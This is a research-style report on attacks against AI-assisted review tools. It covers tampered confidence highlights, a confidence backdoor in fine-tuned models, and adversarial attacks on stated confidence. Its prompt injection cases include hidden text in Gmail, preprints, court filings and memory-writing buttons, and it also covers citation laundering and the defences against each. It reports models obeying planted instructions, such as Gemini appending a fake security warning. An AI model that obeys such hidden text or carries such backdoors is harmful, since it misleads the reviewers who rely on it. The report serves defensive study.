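A low ECE doesn't make scores useful for finding errors. A tool that is right 60% of the time and gives every figure a score of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but the scores don't help the reviewer choose which figures to check. The yes-or-no questions had the best calibration in these tests, but they reached only 0.66, compared with 0.97 for the film reviews, on a measure of how well the scores sort cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

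### How tampering moves the highlights

Suppose an assistant extracts four figures from an invoice, and the tool highlights any figure that scores below 0.7. The fourth figure is wrong, but an adversary raises its score to 0.9 and lowers the first figure's score to 0.5.

| Figure | Correct? | Honest score | Highlighted? | Score after tampering | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.97 | No | 0.50 | Yes |
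| 2 | Yes | 0.62 | Yes | 0.62 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | 0.91 | No | 0.91 | No |
| 4 | No | 0.55 | Yes | 0.90 | No |

With the original scores, the reviewer checks figures 2 and 4 and finds the error. After the tampering, she checks figures 1 and 2, finds both correct, and approves the invoice. She has done the same amount of work and has no reason to suspect anything. A calibration test is unlikely to reveal the tampering, because in a test of 1,000 figures these two changes would move the expected calibration error (ECE) by at most about 0.002.

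Raising the fourth score hides the error by removing that figure's highlight. Lowering the first score only keeps the number of highlights at two. If the adversary could only lower scores, the fourth figure would stay highlighted, and a reviewer who checked every highlight would still catch the error. He could still succeed by creating so many highlights that she gave up. If the tool always highlighted the two lowest scores, he could also push figures 1 and 3 below 0.55, and figure 4 would lose its highlight.

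This difference matters because the main published attacks on confidence lower it. Researchers tested those attacks on models, without reviewers, and the user studies of highlighting described below involved no tampering. The claim that tampered highlights would move a reviewer's attention as in this example is therefore an inference.

### A backdoor that makes a model unsure

A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model and activated by a pattern in the input, called the trigger. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built one that changes a model's confidence without changing its answer. The attacker has to train the model, so this is an attack that a supplier could carry out.

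They fine-tuned four open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a trigger. The training minimised a sum of two terms:

λ × KL(U ‖ P) + L_answer

P is the model's probabilities for the answer options when the trigger is present, and U is the target, which gives every option the same probability. KL measures how far P is from U. L_answer penalizes departures from the model's original answer, and λ sets the balance between the terms.

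The questions had six options, so an even spread gives each about 0.167. For example, the model might originally give B a probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.01. With the trigger, it might give B 0.170 and the others 0.166 each. The answer is still B, but its score is far below any sensible cutoff.

The attack succeeded on 97.2% of questions for one model and 100% for the other three with the simplest trigger, a short string before the request for an answer. Rewording that request or rewriting part of the prompt in Shakespearean style worked about as well. Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success, so these rates don't measure how far confidence fell.

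The backdoor mostly kept working when the prompt or the type of question changed. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral 7B and stayed at 100% for the other models. On medical exam questions, which were unlike the training data, the rate fell to 57.2% for Mistral 7B but remained high for the others.

A customer who receives a compromised model can't easily repair it. Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on Mistral. Training the model further on 2,000 clean examples left the attack's success rate at 100%. Deleting words that made the prompt look unnatural reduced it to 98%, and removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%.

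In all of these results, the attack makes the model less sure. Zeng and colleagues expect this to make people distrust its output, but they didn't test it on anyone. In a co-audit tool, the attack could make a reviewer waste time on correct answers or reject them. To hide a wrong answer, the supplier would have to train the model towards certainty. This looks feasible because the formula allows any target in place of U, but these experiments didn't test it. The attack also covers only multiple-choice questions. Zeng and colleagues point out that uncertainty is hard even to define for free text, where several responses may be good.

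### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the number that a model writes when asked how sure it is. The attacker doesn't need to train the model or see inside it. The attacker changes the question, the worked example in the prompt, or the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and keeps the changes that lower the stated confidence.

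They used 200 questions from each set, covering general knowledge, medicine and reasoning. Their attacks on the question's wording replaced words with synonyms, added typos, or swapped and removed words, within a limit on how much the meaning could change. The table shows averages, in percentage points of confidence.

| Model and attack | Drop over all questions | Questions affected | Drop where affected |
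|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, targeted synonyms | 5.8 | 29.3% | 18.5 |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, random word changes | 7.6 | 42.5% | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o, random word changes | 4.8 | 37.9% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o, targeted synonyms and typos | 6.6 | 46.7% | 11.9 |

These effects are modest. In the invoice example, a drop of 18.5 points would lower the third figure from 0.91 to about 0.73, still above the cutoff, so no new highlight would appear. The attacks are also clumsy, because they often change the answer. Targeted synonyms changed the answer on 22% of the questions that the two smaller models had answered correctly, and random word changes did so on 42%.

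Obadinma and Zhu also searched for a string of words that, when placed in the system prompt, lowers a model's confidence on any question. An operator could put such a string there, and it would affect every later question. The largest average drop was 29.5 points, for Llama 3 8B in one setting. The average over all settings was 10.3 points for Llama and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. The string also changed 56% of Llama's correct answers, but random words about confidence changed 45%, so most of that disruption didn't depend on the search.

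Obadinma and Zhu didn't try to raise confidence. They say it is possible, but there is less room for it because models already state high confidence. That is true on average, but an adversary who wants to hide an error only has to raise one score past the cutoff.

An attacker who can trick a model into a wrong answer may also get a high confidence score without targeting the score itself. In a preliminary test, Obadinma and Zhu used film-review sentences that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge them. The alterations made the models less accurate, but stated confidence fell by 5% at most. For a reviewer, this is probably more worrying than deliberate attacks on confidence.

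Other tests also suggest that stated confidence depends only loosely on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from questions, average confidence stayed within 15 points of the original, even with most of the text gone. But it changed a lot when they added phrases telling the model to change how confident it was. An attacker could exploit this through indirect prompt injection. For example, someone sending an invoice could hide an instruction in it to report high confidence, although Obadinma and Zhu didn't test instructions hidden in documents.

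Asking for confidence in other ways gives more varied scores, but they are easier to attack. On one question set, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 94.7% when asked directly, and swapping in targeted synonyms lowered it only to 94.4%. When asked for its confidence in each step of its reasoning, it averaged 69.5%, which fell to 62.4%. So stated confidence looks robust partly because models are confident about nearly everything, which also makes the scores less useful for choosing what to check.

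The defences worked badly. Obadinma and Zhu tried rewording the prompt and averaging over randomly altered copies of it, both of which can disrupt an attacker's carefully chosen words. But these methods also changed the scores on prompts that had not been attacked. In one case, rewording raised the average confidence on such prompts by 24.8 points. In another, confidence under attack was 34.5 points below normal after rewording, although the attack alone had lowered it by at most 13.6 points for prompts of that kind. Filters meant to catch suspicious prompts let most of them through.

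The attacks widened the disagreement between the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities, which might help defenders. A tool with access to both could warn the reviewer when they diverge, though someone would first have to measure its false alarm rate. The newest model in these experiments was GPT-4o, so current models may behave differently.

### A visible score can guide the adversary

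An adversary who sees only a model's answers has a hard time finding an input that fools it. If he changes a word and the answer stays the same, he doesn't know whether the change helped. If he can also see the model's confidence score, and it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, he knows the change helped, so he keeps it and tries another.

Formento and colleagues tested an attack on confidence scores using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their program selects up to five words in a text and tries synonyms for each. It keeps a synonym if the model's confidence in its answer drops, and stops when the answer changes. They got the confidence score by prompting the model for several guesses and then for its confidence in each, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". An answer scores higher when the model guesses it more often and gives those guesses higher confidence ratings.

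In one example, the model first gave a favourable film review a score of 0.13 for "negative". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the score to 0.33. The answer was still "positive", but the attacker could see from the score that the change had helped. Then replacing "look" with "heed" raised the score to 0.78 and changed the answer to "negative".

| Model and task | Success rate with the score as a guide | Best rate without it |
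|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, film reviews | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3, news topics | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3, yes-or-no questions | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral, film reviews | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral, news topics | 38.3% | 26.4% |
| Mistral, yes-or-no questions | 39.3% | 31.0% |

The score helped attackers in all six comparisons, though barely in one, and most attempts still failed. Successful attacks also took fewer queries with the score, averaging about 26 against Llama on film reviews, compared with 83 and 171 for the two rival methods that searched without one.

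In the film review example, Formento and colleagues let the program continue after the answer had changed, and two more synonyms raised the model's stated confidence in the wrong answer from 0.78 to 0.97. An adversary trying to hide an error would need to raise confidence in this way. This is only an illustration, though, and the paper gives no success rate for this further step. The review was also barely English by then, so a person reading it would probably have noticed.

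A supplier who knows which assistant his customer uses could do something similar in private, running drafts of an invoice through the same tool until it misreads the figure he is targeting and gives the misreading a confidence score above the cutoff. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used short texts with a few possible answers.

Showing rough categories instead of exact numbers may not be a good defence. Formento and colleagues had only five categories, but they recovered a finer score by asking for several guesses, 20 of them for film reviews and news. Limiting the number of queries would slow the attack, although 26 queries is not many.

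### Highlights in code completion

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether highlights help when no one has tampered with them. They recruited 30 people with Python experience at a large US technology company and gave each three short coding tasks that started from flawed AI-written code. The code had no highlights in one task, highlights based on token probabilities in another, and highlights from the edit model in the third. Participants had ten minutes per task and could run a set of tests on their code.

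| Average | No highlights | Token probabilities | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlights based on token probabilities did no better than no highlights on any measure. With highlights from the edit model, people finished significantly faster than with those based on token probabilities. They also finished somewhat faster than with no highlights, though that difference was not significant by the usual standard, and added fewer characters. The differences in tests passed look large, but with so few participants they could be due to chance.

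The edit model had an unusual advantage because it was built from other programmers' repairs to exactly the same code. A predictor for new code would have to generalise, so its highlights would be less accurate. Even the very good highlights in this study had only modest benefits.

The token-probability highlights often marked correct code, such as the words "class", "if" and "return", and missed obvious errors, such as a wrongly named function. They pointed participants away from the errors, much as an adversary's highlights would, though no one intended this. Participants passed fewer tests with these highlights than with none, but the difference was not significant.

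Tampered highlights could still be harmful despite this result. The participants could also find errors by running tests, and they evidently had a low opinion of these highlights. An adversary would do better to take a good tool and change only the highlight that matters to the attack, because the reviewer would then have good reason to rely on the highlights.

### Errors outside the highlights

Translators' tools pose the same problem. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) describes a program that highlights where a text and its translation differ in meaning. The program deletes a phrase and its counterpart in the translation, one pair at a time, and checks whether a model then rates the remaining texts as more alike. If it does, the deleted phrases probably differed in meaning, and the program highlights them.

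In one study, 40 people who knew Portuguese and English looked for serious errors in English translations, some with highlights and some without. The researchers had planted 10 errors that reversed the meaning by changing a word or two, such as "harms" for "benefits". Another 10 errors came from an existing test set, and many of these were whole phrases with no basis in the original. The remaining 30 translations had no serious error.

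Highlights helped people find a significantly larger share of reversed meanings but made no significant difference for the errors from the test set. Briakou and colleagues suggest that people notice an added phrase even without highlights because it makes the translation too long. If so, highlights help most with small errors that are easy to overlook, and losing accurate highlights would hurt reviewers most on those errors.

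Participants rated the highlights 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness, but some complained of many false positives, and some worried that relying on the highlights would make them less aware of errors in the rest of the text. In an earlier study of French and Spanish by the same researchers, one participant found added or changed words that weren't highlighted. The worry about relying on highlights is reasonable, but it is an opinion from a survey, and Briakou and colleagues didn't measure whether people with highlights missed more of the errors outside them.

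A reviewer can partly protect herself by also checking a few unhighlighted items at random. In the invoice example, figures 3 and 4 have no highlight after the tampering, so checking one of them gives her an even chance of finding the error. If there were 90 unhighlighted figures and one was wrong, checking 10 would find the error only 11% of the time.

Some errors can't be highlighted because they are omissions. In one of Vasconcelos and colleagues' tasks, the code had to convert a number to base 7, and the AI's version added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit model highlighted only that "0". Deleting it made the code pass all the tests, but the code still failed in one special case the tests didn't cover.

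The edit model was unlikely to reveal such a gap. It counted a token as edited if a programmer changed it, deleted it or commented it out, so fixing a gap by adding a new line left no mark on the existing tokens. Token probabilities have the same limitation, since the code-generating model gives no score to a line it didn't write.

Briakou and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem. It compares two texts, so it can highlight a phrase in one that has no counterpart in the other. In one of their examples, an English sentence contains "for many years" and the French version has no equivalent. If the French were a translation of the English, the highlight would mark the words in the original that the translation left out. The method needs an original to compare with, and the reviewer has to look at both texts.

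Without such a comparison, an adversary can easily avoid highlights by making the assistant leave something out. Suppose a planted instruction makes an assistant omit one company from a list of overdue accounts. Every line on the list is correct and may well have a high score. The reviewer could check every line and find nothing wrong unless she went back to the ledger.

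## Generated summaries and descriptions

The reviewer in the last example could have found the missing company by reading the ledger, but people use summaries to avoid reading the original. If someone asks an assistant only for a summary, the summary is the AI output. It becomes a checking aid when a reviewer reads it instead of the original to judge something else.

Suppose an assistant compares three twenty-page quotes for cleaning an office and recommends one. Beside the recommendation, the tool shows a half-page summary of each quote. The reviewer checks the recommendation against the summaries, so she can only catch a bad recommendation if the summaries are right. But the cleaning companies wrote the quotes, so each controls some of the text that the model summarises. An outsider can influence almost nothing in ColDeco's template-based descriptions, but any word of the source can affect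 a model-written summary.

She can check a claim in the summary by looking it up in the quote, but when the summary omits something, she has no claim to look up. Every sentence she checks will still be accurate if one company gets the model to leave out a clause that raises the price after six months.

Most documented cases involve AI summaries or reviews of documents that people wrote, so they aren't strictly co-audit. They are relevant because a co-audit tool would produce its summaries in the same way.

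### The text behind the page

Emails, web pages, PDFs and Word files can contain text that a person can't see, such as white text on a white background. Software that extracts the text usually discards the colour and passes on the words. *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a 2025 warning by Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, that a tool summarising a legal brief reads "the full text layer rather than only what appears to the eye".

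The extra text is harmful mainly because the model can treat it as instructions rather than as material to summarise. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that many services join their own instructions, the user's request and the uploaded document into one long prompt without a clear boundary. The model has learned to follow instructions in its prompt and can't reliably tell who wrote them.

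Lian and colleagues tested seven services by uploading Word documents and asking for a summary. Each document had one instruction in the middle, in ordinary visible text. The researchers didn't need to hide it, because a person who wants a summary often hasn't read the document.

| What the planted instruction asked for | Services that followed it, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Claim that the document could not be processed | 3 |
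| Reply with an unrelated sentence | 3 |
| Send the user to a website | 4 |
| Describe the document as outdated and useless | 5 |

ChatGPT and Claude ignored all four instructions, while Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi followed all of them. The most successful attack would also be the hardest for users to notice, because a dismissive summary still looks like a summary. Lian and colleagues report only whether each service followed an instruction, not how often, even though Kimi's answers varied when they repeated the same test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one measured whether users believed the summaries.

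### The false warning in Gmail

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration that an unnamed researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for people who find security flaws in AI products. The attacker added a passage addressed to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to an ordinary-looking email and styled the passage so that Gmail showed only blank space. The email needed no links or attachments, so spam filters had little to detect.

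When the recipient asked Gemini for a summary, Gemini received the email's underlying markup, including the hidden passage. The passage included an instruction to end the response with a warning, and Gemini followed it. Below the summary, the recipient saw a message that seemed to come from Google, saying that someone had compromised her Gmail password and giving a phone number to call. Rereading the email would not have helped her, because the passage was invisible and she had little reason to look for the source of a Google security alert in someone else's email.

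This was a demonstration, and Figueroa gives no success rate. He assumes that a recipient would trust the warning and call the number, but nobody tested that on people. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reports that, according to Google, nobody had used the trick in a real attack.

Google had already described its defences four weeks earlier. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five additions to the training of the model itself:

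- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files
- reminders, placed around the content, to do only what the user asked
- removal of suspicious links from responses
- requests for the user's confirmation before risky actions
- notices that tell users when Google has blocked something

After the demonstration, Google pointed to many of the same measures. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google said it kept updating its collection of malicious prompts and training its models to resist them. According to The National CIO Review's *Invisible AI Prompt Threats Undermining Gmail Security*, Google was already rolling out some of the mitigations and still developing others.

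Two of the five defences wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the warning contained a phone number and no link, and Gemini took no action that needed confirming. Many safeguards for AI assistants are meant to prevent harmful actions, such as deleting a calendar entry. A misleading summary does harm by giving the reader a false belief, so protection has to come from the model's training, the classifiers and the reminders.

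### Preprints with instructions for reviewers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their own preprints, meant for any language model that a peer reviewer gave the paper to. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint server arXiv for phrases typical of these instructions on 7 July 2025 and found 18 such papers.

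Ten of the papers contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request that the model recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to admit. An editor would probably find reviews based on these outlines hardest to spot, because a review with some small criticisms looks balanced.

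Lin calls the count a lower bound. Authors could hide an instruction in the version they submit and remove it before posting the paper publicly, and outsiders can't search conference submission systems. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers or in published papers.

One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin answers that an author setting a real trap would request something that doesn't benefit them, such as a review of a different paper. All 18 papers contained requests for favourable treatment.

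There is some evidence that such instructions affect what a model writes. Lin cites work by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised the average score in model-written reviews from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a critical review. Lin reports no case in which an editor accepted a paper because of a hidden prompt.

Opportunities for such attacks are growing, however. Beginning with its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives every submitted paper an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. The AI review has no score, and senior committee members see it first. It works much like a checking aid for them, so if a hidden instruction in a paper softened the review, the softened version would reach the people who decide whether to accept the paper.

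### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, published in February 2026, describes a button on some company websites that opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so this instruction could influence summaries and other answers weeks later.

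Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. One of the businesses sold security products. Anyone could get free software for adding such buttons. The software was marketed as a way to improve the chance of being cited by AI.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a manipulated recommendation is hypothetical.

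Unlike the hidden text in emails and preprints, these prompts arrive as the user's own request. A careful user can see them in the link or the input box, but a defence that follows the user's instructions and ignores those in documents may let them through. If the assistant keeps the instruction in memory, it may give a biased answer to a reviewer who later asks whether one of the company's articles is reliable.

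### A court filing in Connecticut

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion with a Connecticut court. The motion contained instructions, in white 3-point type, for any AI system reading it to agree with the filing and help reverse a clerk's earlier decision against him. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space and found the text.

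*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from the court's decision of 6 August. The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's AI systems, but the judge, Walter Spader, did not find this credible. The plaintiff had also hidden jokes in later filings, including one on the morning of his hearing. Spader wrote that the hidden text had no effect on any ruling because the court doesn't use AI to review filings, but that the attempt was itself an abuse. He let the case continue but required the plaintiff to file on paper instead of electronically.

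Connecticut's rules on generative AI, introduced only that June, require people to verify what an AI tool produces before they file it. Spader pointed out that this requirement doesn't address someone who manipulates what goes into another person's tool, so he relied on the court's general authority over its proceedings.

Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, says this is apparently the first confirmed attack of its kind on an American court. He also describes a Brazilian labour court case from May 2026, in which two lawyers hid text telling an AI to contest their petition only superficially. Ward says the text was meant for the court's AI, but an instruction to contest a petition makes more sense for an opposing lawyer's AI. That court also found the text in time, and Masnick reports that it fined the lawyers.

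404 Media uploaded the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the injected text and ignored it. This was one attempt, and a model's later account isn't strong evidence of what happened. A user who didn't ask might not have learned that the text was there.

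### Attempts and changed decisions

None of these cases shows that a hidden instruction changed anyone's decision. The Connecticut ruling excludes such an effect on that court's decision, and the Gmail attack was a demonstration. For the preprints and the buttons, nobody has reported what the recipients did.

Known cases are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because people mostly discover the failures, when someone notices odd white space or a model produces something bizarre. A successful attack would leave the reader with an ordinary-looking summary and no reason to investigate.

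An altered summary would probably mislead some readers. In experiments by Danry and colleagues, people moved towards an AI system's false verdicts, and more so when it gave an explanation. Those experiments used headlines and short explanations, so extending the result to summaries of whole documents is an inference. In code review, the text accompanying a change can sway an automated reviewer, though that is evidence about models rather than people.

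### How common the instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. They reviewed the matches, partly in groups, to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the crawl.

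To learn more about what people use the instructions for, the researchers added examples from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. About 87% of these were invisible to visitors. The researchers can't use the larger collection to estimate how common the instructions are, because they searched those two services specifically for such phrases. An instruction can have more than one purpose.

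| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of the instructions found in the crawl look like attempts by website owners to get rid of programs that copy their pages. Site operators had placed about four fifths of the instructions on their own sites. The promotional instructions, about a tenth of the collection, are a greater threat to reviewers. They include 502 that demand positive reviews and 48 that promote job candidates.

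Eight pages per million is a minimum for the public web. The search would have missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages, text inside images, and sites that show their instructions only to AI visitors. It also did not cover emails, court filings or manuscripts under review. The number may have grown since. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

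The researchers also tested how often the instructions work. They took 100 of them, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. For commercial models such as GPT, it was 0.6% across all formats.

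A targeted attack might succeed more often than these low rates suggest. The 100 instructions were fixed strings, and many of the instructions on the web only ask for nonsense. An adversary targeting a particular reviewer could write an instruction for her assistant and test it beforehand. The researchers also counted whether a model followed the instruction instead of summarising, so they may have missed slightly slanted summaries. Some of the apparent resistance came from failed runs. When models received the complete raw page, about a quarter of the runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway.

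### Showing the reviewer what the machine read

The most direct defence against hidden text is to show the reviewer what the model received. A tool could display the extracted text beside the summary and mark any passage that isn't visible on the page.

Lin proposes a way to find such passages automatically. The software extracts the text from the file and also uses character recognition to read the words in an image of the page. If the file contains 900 words and the image only 840, the tool can show the reviewer the other 60. Lin doesn't report a test of how reliably this works. Errors in character recognition would cause some false alarms, and so would harmless invisible text, such as the image descriptions that many web pages provide for blind users.

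Spader's order to file on paper has a similar effect, because white text disappears on a printed page. According to 404 Media, the plaintiff objected that light grey text could survive printing and scanning.

Figueroa recommends a simpler method, removing invisible text before the model sees it. The reviewer then doesn't have to read a second panel, which she probably wouldn't keep doing if she was using summaries to save time. But the software has to remove the hidden passages before it converts the page to plain text. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed planted instructions in 3.9% of runs with plain text, compared with 1.1% when the page kept its markup. They suggest that the markup shows the model which text is hidden.

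None of these methods would have stopped Lian and colleagues' attacks, whose instructions were in plain view.

### Separating data from instructions

Other defences try to make the model treat a document only as data. The software can put markers around the document, add a reminder not to follow instructions inside it, or repeat the user's request after it. Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks. Google uses both reminders and training, and Microsoft lists separating user instructions from outside content as one of its safeguards.

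*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) explains that markers and reminders are weak because they are text in the same prompt as the planted instruction and compete with it for the model's attention. They work only if the model obeys the reminder, and the attacker exploits the same tendency to obey text in the prompt.

There is little public evidence on how well commercial defences work. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes a sensible method of running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with a defence switched on and then off. He says training has made Gemini better at ignoring injected instructions and has reduced the success rate of attacks, but he gives no figures. He also writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

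Even if a model perfectly separated instructions from the rest of the text, a reviewer would still be exposed to false statements. For example, a cleaning company could falsely claim in its price quote that it is certified. A model that ignored every instruction in the quote would still include that claim in its summary.

### Detecting injected text

A tool can also look for planted instructions and remove them. The simplest detectors search for suspicious phrases, which also flags many innocent texts. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 passages in their crawl that matched their list of phrases, but confirmed fewer than half as real instructions. Classifiers trained on examples of attacks can do better, though Phan and colleagues note that they do worse on kinds of attack that weren't in their training data.

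Google says that when Gemini detects an attack, it may refuse to respond or may answer from the remaining content. In the second case, according to another of its help pages, Google tells the user that "some content was excluded for security reasons", which at least warns her that the summary is incomplete. But an adversary who can post a comment on a web page might exploit this exclusion by planting an obvious attack there, so that the detector keeps the whole page out of the summary.

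Figueroa also suggests scanning the summary itself for phone numbers, links and urgent security language. This would have caught the false warning in Gmail, but it wouldn't catch a summary that leaves out a clause about a price rise.

Phan and colleagues take a different approach. Instead of looking for attacks, their program keeps the parts of a document that are relevant to the user's question. It splits the text into short passages and turns the question and each passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then looks for the set of passages C with the highest value of

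MI(q, C) − α × Var(C)

MI measures how closely the passages relate to the question q. Var measures how much the passages differ from one another, and α sets the weight given to Var. The program calculates MI as −½ log(1 − s²), where s is the similarity between the question and the average of the passages. MI is about 0.51 when s is 0.8 and about 0.02 when s is 0.2. If someone asks who designed a building, a planted instruction to write a shoe advertisement will have little in common with the question or the other passages, so the program will probably drop it.

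Phan and colleagues tested this defence on 694 questions, each with a text of about 4,000 words. They tried five kinds of fixed attack on three open models, and at most 3.31% succeeded. But an attacker who knew the program and all its settings succeeded 23.2% of the time. The researchers still call the defence the only one in their comparison that remained usable against such an attacker.

This defence would probably protect summaries less well, because these results come from questions with specific answers. A request to summarise a cleaning quote gives the program no specific subject to look for. If the program keeps only some of the passages, it may remove the clause about the price rise. It would probably keep an instruction to praise the quote's value for money, because that instruction is on the same subject as the rest of the document.

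## Citations and source links

A citation beside a claim, such as "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]", shows a reviewer who doubts a summary which original document to open. She will usually assume that source 1 exists, that it supports the claim, and that the claim came from it. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the last is the hardest to check.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether a cited source supports a claim and whether the model relied on that source to make it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and has two documents. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin [2]", the source exists but doesn't support the claim. If it answers "Berlin [1]", the source supports the claim, but the model may have produced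 "Berlin" from its training and then attached whichever document matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The reviewer sees the same "[1]" whether or not document 1 influenced the answer.

A citation is *correct* if the source supports the claim, and *faithful* if the source also helped cause the model to make the claim.

### How a model attaches a citation

Most tools that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program fetches documents that seem relevant to the question, numbers them and puts them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. The model usually writes the citation numbers too. It generates "[2]" the same way it generates any other token, so nothing guarantees that the number matches the document the claim came from.

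Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding a phrase to a document could lead Command R+, a model its developer trained to answer questions with citations, to cite that document. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer into a document it hadn't cited for that phrase, then asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if the document was relevant to the question, and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

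In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. The model switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model with extra training to give correct answers did no better.

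These rates may overstate unfaithfulness because, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, a model told to answer from the documents could reasonably cite the cartoon summary once it contains the words. An attacker would also have to guess the wording of an answer in advance. Still, the test shows that someone who can edit one document can sometimes redirect a citation without changing the answer.

### Citation laundering

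Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, describes an attack that changes both. In *citation laundering*, an adversary gets a model to give a wrong answer of his choice and to cite a trusted source that doesn't support it. He controls one of the documents that the model receives and can't alter the others, which still contain the evidence for the right answer. He has to meet two conditions:

- **Answer:** the model states his wrong answer despite the correct evidence.
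- **Citation:** the model cites the trusted source he has picked, instead of his own document.

One test question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. They did, but the adversary wanted the model to answer "no". The attack succeeded if the model gave that answer and cited a genuine document needed to answer the question correctly.

Guo's adversary writes a short, encyclopedia-style passage that states the wrong answer as fact and links it to the trusted source. Unlike the attacks that hide instructions in emails and preprints, this one doesn't instruct the model to do anything. For comparison, Guo also tested a passage that tells the model what to answer and which source to cite.

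The tests covered six small open models and 100 questions each from MultiModalQA and HotpotQA, two collections whose questions require facts from more than one source. Each question came with three documents, one of them the adversary's. The table shows the results for MultiModalQA. An answer counts as laundered if it is wrong in the way the adversary intended and cites the source the adversary intended.

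| Model | Wrong answers, no instruction | Laundered, no instruction | Wrong answers, instruction | Laundered, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 48% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 68% | 13% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 9% | 52% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88% | 27% | 48% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85% | 64% | 88% | 84% |

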